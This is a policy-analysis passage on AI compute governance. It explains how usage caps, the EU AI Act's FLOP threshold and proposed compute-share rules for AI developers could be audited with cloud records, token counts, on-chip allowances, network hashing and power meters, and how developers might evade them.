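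Their first principle is to count all the compute the developer uses on a project, including failed experiments and models that serve only to train other models. They argue that a narrower count would encourage developers to move work into the excluded categories. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding abandoned experiments and counting only the final training run. If a developer trains five versions of a model at 6 × 10²³ FLOP each and releases the best one, the total is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the first approach and 6 × 10²³ FLOP under the second. Counting everything is easier for a cloud audit because the provider doesn't need to know which version the developer kept.

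Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. A cloud provider usually can't see what a job is for, so the customer would have to claim the exemption and an auditor would have to check it. A customer who used 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could get below the example's cap if 10% of the work were exempted. When Anthropic measured its own safety research, it had to decide how to classify work that both reduces risk and makes a model more capable, even though it faced no cap.

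A customer can also buy answers from another company's model instead of running one. The cloud provider then records the chips under the company that runs the model. Casper and colleagues would count these purchases towards the customer's total and allow a reasonable estimate when the exact compute is unknown. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, which is useful because the customer knows what it paid. If the company running the model also counts the work, the same FLOP appear in two totals. This double counting is acceptable when each total has its own cap, but a regulator who added the two totals would overstate the compute used.

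These estimates and exemptions leave room for manipulation, so Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that justifies each one. An auditor given only a FLOP total couldn't tell how much the estimates and exemptions had affected it.

### Resellers, affiliates and several clouds

The auditor also has to work out who the customer is. Suppose a cloud provider rents 2,000 chips to a reseller, which rents 500 to each of four companies. At 40% utilisation, the cloud provider would record one customer using 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, twice the cap, while the reseller would record four customers using 1.5 × 10²⁴ each, all within it. An auditor who added the two businesses' reports together would count these chip-hours twice.

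The cloud provider could mark those chips as resold, and the reseller could report which companies used them. The auditor could then check that the reseller's totals add up to what the cloud provider supplied. The auditor would also have to match names across the reports, because one of the four companies might rent another 600 chips directly, bringing its total to 1,100 and exceeding the cap.

Affiliated companies cause a similar problem. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer can include several legal entities in a formal partnership, which prevents partners from splitting a project to stay below a threshold. But a company can evade a cap by using a shell company and hiding the connection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that chip exporters check for such connections before a sale by collecting information on high-risk customers' parent companies, owners and directors, then searching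 corporate records for links to restricted companies. The same information could help group cloud customers, but the search would miss owners who don't appear in the records.

Ownership rules must also cover joint ventures. If two companies each own half of a business that uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting half towards each owner's total lets a company reduce its recorded usage by bringing in a partner. Counting the full amount towards both prevents this but may penalise a company that had little control over how the chips were used.

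A customer can also split its work among providers that don't know about its use of the others. With 400 chips at each of three clouds, it uses 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each in 90 days, for a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴. Avellar and Grunewald therefore say providers would probably need to share information through a common platform, as banks do to detect fraud.

The audit could miss the customer in this example if its threshold for inclusion were too high. With a threshold of one million GPU-hours a quarter, the customer would not appear in any report, because 400 chips running for 90 days use only 864,000. To detect a customer who splits the maximum usage evenly among ten clouds, the audit would need a threshold below a tenth of the cap.

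The platform would also need to know when the usage happened. Suppose a customer uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on one cloud, spread evenly over 90 days, then moves to another cloud and does the same over the next 90. If each provider reports only its busiest 90 days, the two figures add up to 4 × 10²⁴, but the customer never used more than 2 × 10²⁴ in any 90-day period. Daily totals from each provider would avoid this false alarm.

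Even if cloud providers shared their records, they wouldn't see work done on a customer's own chips. A company could rent just under the limit of compute and do the rest in its own data centre.

### The EU's threshold for a single model

The European Union's AI Act uses a FLOP total for a different purpose. If training a general-purpose AI model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and could pose systemic risks. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer's other duties include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

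These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a survey of ways to oversee AI models in use, lists the 10²⁵ threshold as in force. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because they thought the current threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

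The EU figure is a lifetime total for one model. A developer could train five models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, or 4.5 × 10²⁵ in all, without triggering the presumption for any of them. A customer who used the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP allowed in every 90 days could put 10²⁵ into one model after 300 days. The rolling cap would slow that customer down, whereas the EU threshold doesn't limit computing.

Developers estimate their own totals, and the Commission published guidelines on their obligations in 2025. The totals depend heavily on what developers have to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The AI Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which is further training after pre-training.

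Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates for a regulator to compare. One uses the hardware formula. The other multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) active at each step and by the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the second formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Both are about four times the threshold, so the difference doesn't affect the model's status.

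Across 23 models, the hardware and parameter estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This difference matters only for models near the threshold. A rolling cap would probably produce close cases more often, because customers who need more compute have a reason to use almost all of their allowance.

Cloud records could help check a developer's estimate, but they give only an upper limit on the compute used for training, since the customer may have used the same chips for other work. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand the records. Erben and colleagues, who point out these limits, suggest that developers could instead voluntarily request the records from their cloud providers as proof of compliance.

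### Token counts as evidence

Customers who send requests to a company's model don't rent chips, so the closest equivalent to an allocation log is a count of tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS already record the tokens that each request uses, according to Ansari. The records distinguish input from output and, for some models, list hidden reasoning and text reused from a cache separately.

To convert tokens into FLOP, a regulator needs to know the model's size, which many companies keep secret. Processing one token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A customer using that model would have to process 15 trillion tokens in 90 days to reach 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 10 billion active parameters, it would take 150 trillion tokens. Cached tokens would need a lower weight in this calculation.

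Ansari rates token accounting as "currently deployable", but this means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, not that the records would stand up as evidence. In ordinary billing, the customer has a reason to dispute a count that is too high, and the provider has a reason to correct one that is too low. Under a usage cap, both may prefer a low count, because the customer wants to keep working and the provider wants to keep selling. A provider could bill its customer accurately and report a lower figure to the regulator. An auditor could detect this by comparing the reported figure with the customer's payments, but free or internal usage may not produce a bill.

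Usage records may also be deleted before an auditor can check them. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default, and Google keeps similar logs for 90 days under its standard terms. If request-level usage records followed the same schedules, an auditor who arrived after six months could read the monthly bills but couldn't check most of them against individual requests.

Token accounting is weakest against an operator that controls the whole system. Ansari considers it inadequate against a state that runs models on its own machines, because the state could choose not to produce the records. None of the 20 methods in the survey gives adequate protection in that case, and only three give partial protection. These ratings are mostly one person's judgements. A second rater scored how close seven of the methods were to practical use and agreed exactly on five.

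The records would be more trustworthy if the model ran in a protected part of the hardware that can prove which program ran. Ansari expects this to take two or three years, mainly because AI companies haven't yet built it into the services they sell.

### Confidentiality and privacy

The more detail an audit collects, the more it reveals about the customer. A half-yearly total shows little except the customer's size. Daily totals could show when a company started a large training run, how long it lasted and whether it stopped early. Competitors would find this valuable, and a platform that let cloud providers see one another's records would also show them who their rivals' largest customers are. Erben and colleagues expect cloud providers to object if an audit threatens their clients' confidentiality. They consider utilisation figures less sensitive than details of a model's design and training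 data, which is a reason to prefer the hardware formula to the one based on parameters.

Cloud providers could send daily totals to the regulator instead of sharing them with one another. The regulator would combine the accounts that belong to the same owner and contact the providers only when a customer neared the cap. But anyone who broke into the regulator's system could learn about every large customer at once.

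Records of individual requests also raise privacy concerns. Ansari compares monitoring at this level to communications surveillance and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow it. A record of token use can leave out the text of requests, but its times and account names can still show when a particular employee was working.

A daily compute total for each company is enough to check compliance with a 90-day cap. To verify those totals, an auditor could choose a few days at random and examine the records of those days' requests on the provider's premises, with the text removed. The provider would have to keep every day's records until the audit because it wouldn't know which days the auditor would choose.

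## Proposed compute limits on AI developers and the instruments to check them

A developer that owns its data centres also keeps the only records of how it uses them, so no cloud provider can report on it. According to IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research, which means controlling how quickly AI systems become more capable. One proposal that followed would restrict what developers use their chips for, while IFP would first build the instruments to check such restrictions.

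### Minimum shares instead of a cap

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sets out several options for US regulation. Under one of them, a developer would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of its compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company could keep earning money from its existing models while its work on more capable ones slowed.

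A minimum share doesn't cap total computing. A developer with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for capability research, or 10,000 if it doubled its chips. The group would therefore measure how fast models were improving and adjust the percentages.

The result also depends on whether idle chips count towards the total. The group's simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by raising the customer share to 100%. Any compute that didn't serve customers would then have to sit idle, which implies that idle chips don't count. In that case, a developer with 100,000 chips whose customers need only 50,000 could use about 21,400 more for other work and would have to leave about 28,600 idle. If every chip it owned counted, it couldn't reach 70%, because customers would be using only half of them.

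Another option is to let developers use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors wouldn't have to keep a running total of chip-hours, but they would have to decide which of the model's activities counted as AI research.

### Why the averaging period matters

The AI Futures Project does not specify an averaging period for either share, although it uses a monthly period in a separate proposal to limit each company's risk of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how long a developer could devote all its chips to internal work, or to capability research alone, without violating the 70% and 25% minimums.

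| Averaging period | All internal work (30%) | Capability research alone (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 7 days | 2.1 days | 8.4 hours |
| 30 days | 9 days | 1.5 days |
| 90 days | 27 days | 4.5 days |
| 1 year | 110 days | 18 days |

With a quarterly average, a developer could use the whole cluster internally for 27 days and still comply by serving only customers for the rest of the quarter. A daily average would prevent this. If the quarters are fixed, the developer could put 27 days at the end of one quarter and 27 at the start of the next, for 54 days in a row. A rolling 90-day average would allow at most 27 such days in any 90.

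The length of the period doesn't change how much internal computing the developer can do in the long run. Running 100,000 chips for 27 days uses as many chip-hours as running 30,000 for 90 days. But by running more chips at once, the developer could finish a three-month project in under four weeks, and outsiders would have less time to notice a problem.

A very short period is also a problem, because demand varies over the day. Suppose customers use 85% of the chips for twelve hours and 55% for the other twelve. The daily average is exactly 70%, but a rule that applied at every moment would force the developer to leave chips idle each night. Combining a short period with a long one might work better. If customers had to receive at least 50% of compute every day and 70% over any 90 days, the developer could use at most half of each day's compute internally, and could use that much on at most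 54 days in any 90.

### How auditors would check the shares

The AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee. They could use the company's job records to add up the chip-hours in each category, compare the total with what its chips could supply, and check a sample of jobs to see whether they were labeled correctly. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be sufficient.

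Serving customers can also help a developer's own research. An outside firm could generate training data with the developer's model and send it back, or the developer could train on its records of customers' conversations. The group would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data retained from customer use. Auditors would have to check where training data came from as well as how many chip-hours each job used.

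The main check on safety research would be whether the company had published it. Much research makes models both safer and more capable, which is the problem Anthropic faced when it classified its own compute. If a company had to publish everything it did with the 25%, it would pay the full cost of any capability research in that share and give the results to its competitors. But a company might then keep its best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting at about 5%, allowing some exceptions for sensitive code, and raising the share once the arrangement works. In its forecasts, it assumes that published safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

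### Pacing only above a threshold

IFP would make any slowdown conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to serving customers, developing applications, or making AI and society safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster during a slowdown than they do today. IFP doesn't claim that current automation justifies such a step.

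The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be right once companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing sooner, but all of them favour a moderate trial now.

IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and commercial use, but it doesn't recommend a law requiring this. Outsiders could use these figures to estimate the shares, but not to verify them.

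IFP's argument for building verification tools first applies mainly to international agreements. Within the United States, the threat of legal action may already be enough to enforce a limit, but limiting only US companies could put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. An international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centres. Without better tools, IFP argues, pacing could in practice mean a complete pause.

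IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on these tools. It proposes a consortium of government and industry that would provide test hardware and build a data centre designed for verification. It also proposes testing the tools through a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team broke one.

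### An allowance on the chip

One instrument would put the limit in the chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security circuits across an AI chip. Each circuit controls a piece of logic that the chip needs and holds a usage allowance, which falls with every authorised computation. A cryptographically signed licence renews the allowance. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit halts its piece of logic and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand such circuits would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an H100.

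FlexHEG, a related family of designs, puts a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The second processor monitors all instructions and data that pass to and from the chip, and it can count FLOP without double-counting. A third approach would adapt the performance counters that chips already have. This is the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the easiest to defeat, because manufacturers built those counters for debugging and software can access them.

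A falling allowance is a balance granted in advance, so whether it enforces a rolling limit depends on how the regulator renews it. Suppose each chip may run for 1,440 hours in any 90 days, and the regulator grants it 16 hours a day. If unused hours carry over, a chip that sits idle for 45 days saves up 720 hours. It can then run continuously for the next 90 days, using 2,160 hours, which is 50% over the limit. A refilling allowance permits the same excess. If each day's grant expires at midnight, the 90-day total stays close to 1,440 hours.

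Per-chip allowances also divide a developer's limit into fixed shares. When a chip breaks, its allowance is lost unless the regulator can reissue it to another chip. A simple operation count doesn't show whom the work was for, so it could enforce a cap on total computing but not a 70% share for customers. FlexHEG's designers hope to record more, including which data a training run used and how a company deploys its model.

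### A record of network traffic

Another instrument would record the data entering and leaving the building, without altering the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every data link to the outside world to compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data. The same data always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data.

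The inspector receives only the hashes and their times, and the developer keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching requests and answers to a secure facility. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same traffic, without showing the inspector the content. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

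Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, give each side a copy of the signals. Each side can then check the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

The record could help check the 70% share because the designers assume that most of the traffic is answers to outside customers. An auditor could establish how much text left the building each day and average it over any period. But the auditor would need other evidence of who received the text, since a company's own staff may also use the models from outside. The auditor would also have to convert text into chip-hours.

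The traffic record doesn't directly show what happens inside the cluster. It makes the results of undeclared work harder to take out of the building but doesn't stop the work. With enough checks, an inspector could become confident that declared work had filled the cluster's time. Detecting an undeclared job whose results stay inside, or are very small, requires a separate check on how busy the chips were.

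Repeating the work doesn't always give exactly the same output, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, this tolerance could let hidden data leave a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs at 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be copied out in under three days. They consider this the largest remaining gap and expect that making model outputs exactly repeatable would close most of it.

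### Why electricity doesn't reveal the operation count

A power meter outside the chips is attractive because the developer can't alter its reading through software. Every operation uses energy, so it might seem that total energy would show how much computation took place. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. Over any period,

*E* = *rC* + *E*₀

where *E* is the measured energy, *C* the number of operations, *r* the average energy per operation and *E*₀ the energy used for everything else, such as cooling. The meter shows only *E*.

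Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured *r*, the energy used per operation, on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of this range came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic takes far more energy than 8-bit. The values of the numbers also changed the energy by almost a factor of two. Even when all the work used a 16-bit format, *r* ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so a chip that spent 100 joules on computation could have done between 46 trillion and 91 trillion operations.

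They then calculated how much hidden computation a power reading can't rule out, as a share of the most operations the chip could do in the declared format over the same period. Hidden work can't use more energy than the uncertainty about the declared work and the overhead allows, and it has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The bound is the lower of these two limits, so it is zero if the declared work fills the chip's whole capacity.

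In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the A100's peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit operations as for the declared 16-bit ones. The calculation takes the least favourable value of every unknown at once, so hiding this much may not be possible. But the researchers produced two runs with the same total energy, one of which contained extra work equal to 41% of capacity. The true maximum is therefore between 41% and 116%.

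A longer measurement wouldn't narrow this range, because the calculation already assumes a perfect meter and so has no random noise to average out over 90 days. More information about the work does narrow it, as the table shows. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used its declared number format | 1.16 |
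| Repeating the declared work shows its energy cost, and the chip's clock speed and memory use are known | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two measured parts of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip stays loaded throughout, which narrows the range for overhead | 0.059 |

The largest improvements depend on conditions that an inspector can't yet meet or confirm. Inspectors have no deployable way to read the chip's clock speed independently, and without that reading, repeating the work leaves the bound at about 1. The third condition is an assumption about what a cheater would run. Kimpson and colleagues also tested only one chip model and read the energy from the chip's own counter. A meter outside the building would include cooling and power-conversion losses, which add uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues haven't worked out a bound for a whole data centre.

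Even an error of 0.059 would be too large to check the share of capacity used for capability research. A developer allowed to use 5% of its capacity could use almost 11% and still be within the meter's margin of error. The meter also can't show whether the work was for customers, though changes in power use over time may give some clues about the type of work.

### Readiness and costs

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The network design appeared after that survey, so its entry in the table comes from its own designers.

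| Instrument | Can refuse further work? | Works with existing chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site auditors | No | Yes | Currently deployable |
| On-chip allowance | Yes | No, except adapted counters | Requires research and development |
| Network record | No | Yes | Parts exist, but nobody has demonstrated the hardware |
| Power measurement | No | Yes | Currently deployable for coarse detection |

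Because of the power rating, facilities already have meters that can detect a large, steady load. As the A100 study shows, though, the readings don't necessarily establish how many operations took place.

On-chip metering would take the longest to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had it, or 5.5 to 8 years altogether. Chips sold in the meantime would lack it. The network device could go into an existing data centre, and its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

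Measuring power doesn't slow the chips. The network device delays traffic by roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds to remove signals hidden in the traffic's timing. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a deliberately high estimate is that the device would store 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The security circuits in Petrie's design take up little space on the chip, but Ansari found no published estimate of how much a FlexHEG processor would slow the chip it monitors.

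On-site auditors see more confidential information than the other instruments reveal. The network record reveals much less, provided each hash covers enough text. If a hash covered a single word, an inspector could hash every likely word and look for a match. With an on-chip allowance, governments may worry more about control than secrecy, because whoever issues the licences could disable another country's chips. The FlexHEG designers suggest requiring approval from several governments.

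False alarms are hardest to compare. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues assume an inspector who raises no alarm if honest work could explain the energy use. This inspector never accuses an honest developer but misses a lot of hidden work. A stricter inspector would catch more but make some false accusations. In the network record, ordinary faults can look suspicious. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs may have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, and each can leave an answer incomplete.

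A faulty traffic record leads to an investigation, whereas a faulty on-chip meter or a late licence could shut down a service that customers rely on. But the on-chip allowance can stop work as soon as the limit is reached. The other instruments only supply evidence, and like truckers' electronic logs, they have little effect unless somebody checks them and can impose a penalty. An inspector with enough authority could order a monitored building's electricity cut off, but this would also stop permitted work.

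### Undeclared chips

Inspectors can attach network devices or power meters only to data centres they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on supervising known facilities than on finding hidden ones.

The two researchers think outside observers could find most unconcealed facilities with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s. Such a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The smaller a facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The 10,000 figure comes from one analysis of satellite images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The researchers say they can't rule out that an owner could conceal a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing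 the largest would be difficult.

Sales records also leave a gap. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of them to specific facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

A single hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

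Undeclared chips also distort minimum shares. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips and divides them as the AI Futures Project suggests, with 5,000 for capability research. If it uses another 10,000 undeclared chips only for that research, it has 15,000 chips on capability research, three times what it reports, although the undeclared chips are only 9% of its total. The network record and power readings from the declared sites could be accurate and still not reveal the extra chips.

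IFP therefore wants US intelligence agencies to look for unreported data centres using satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications and records of chip sales. On-chip allowances would help with newer chips, because a hidden chip would stop working when its licence ran out, but chips made without an allowance would keep running.
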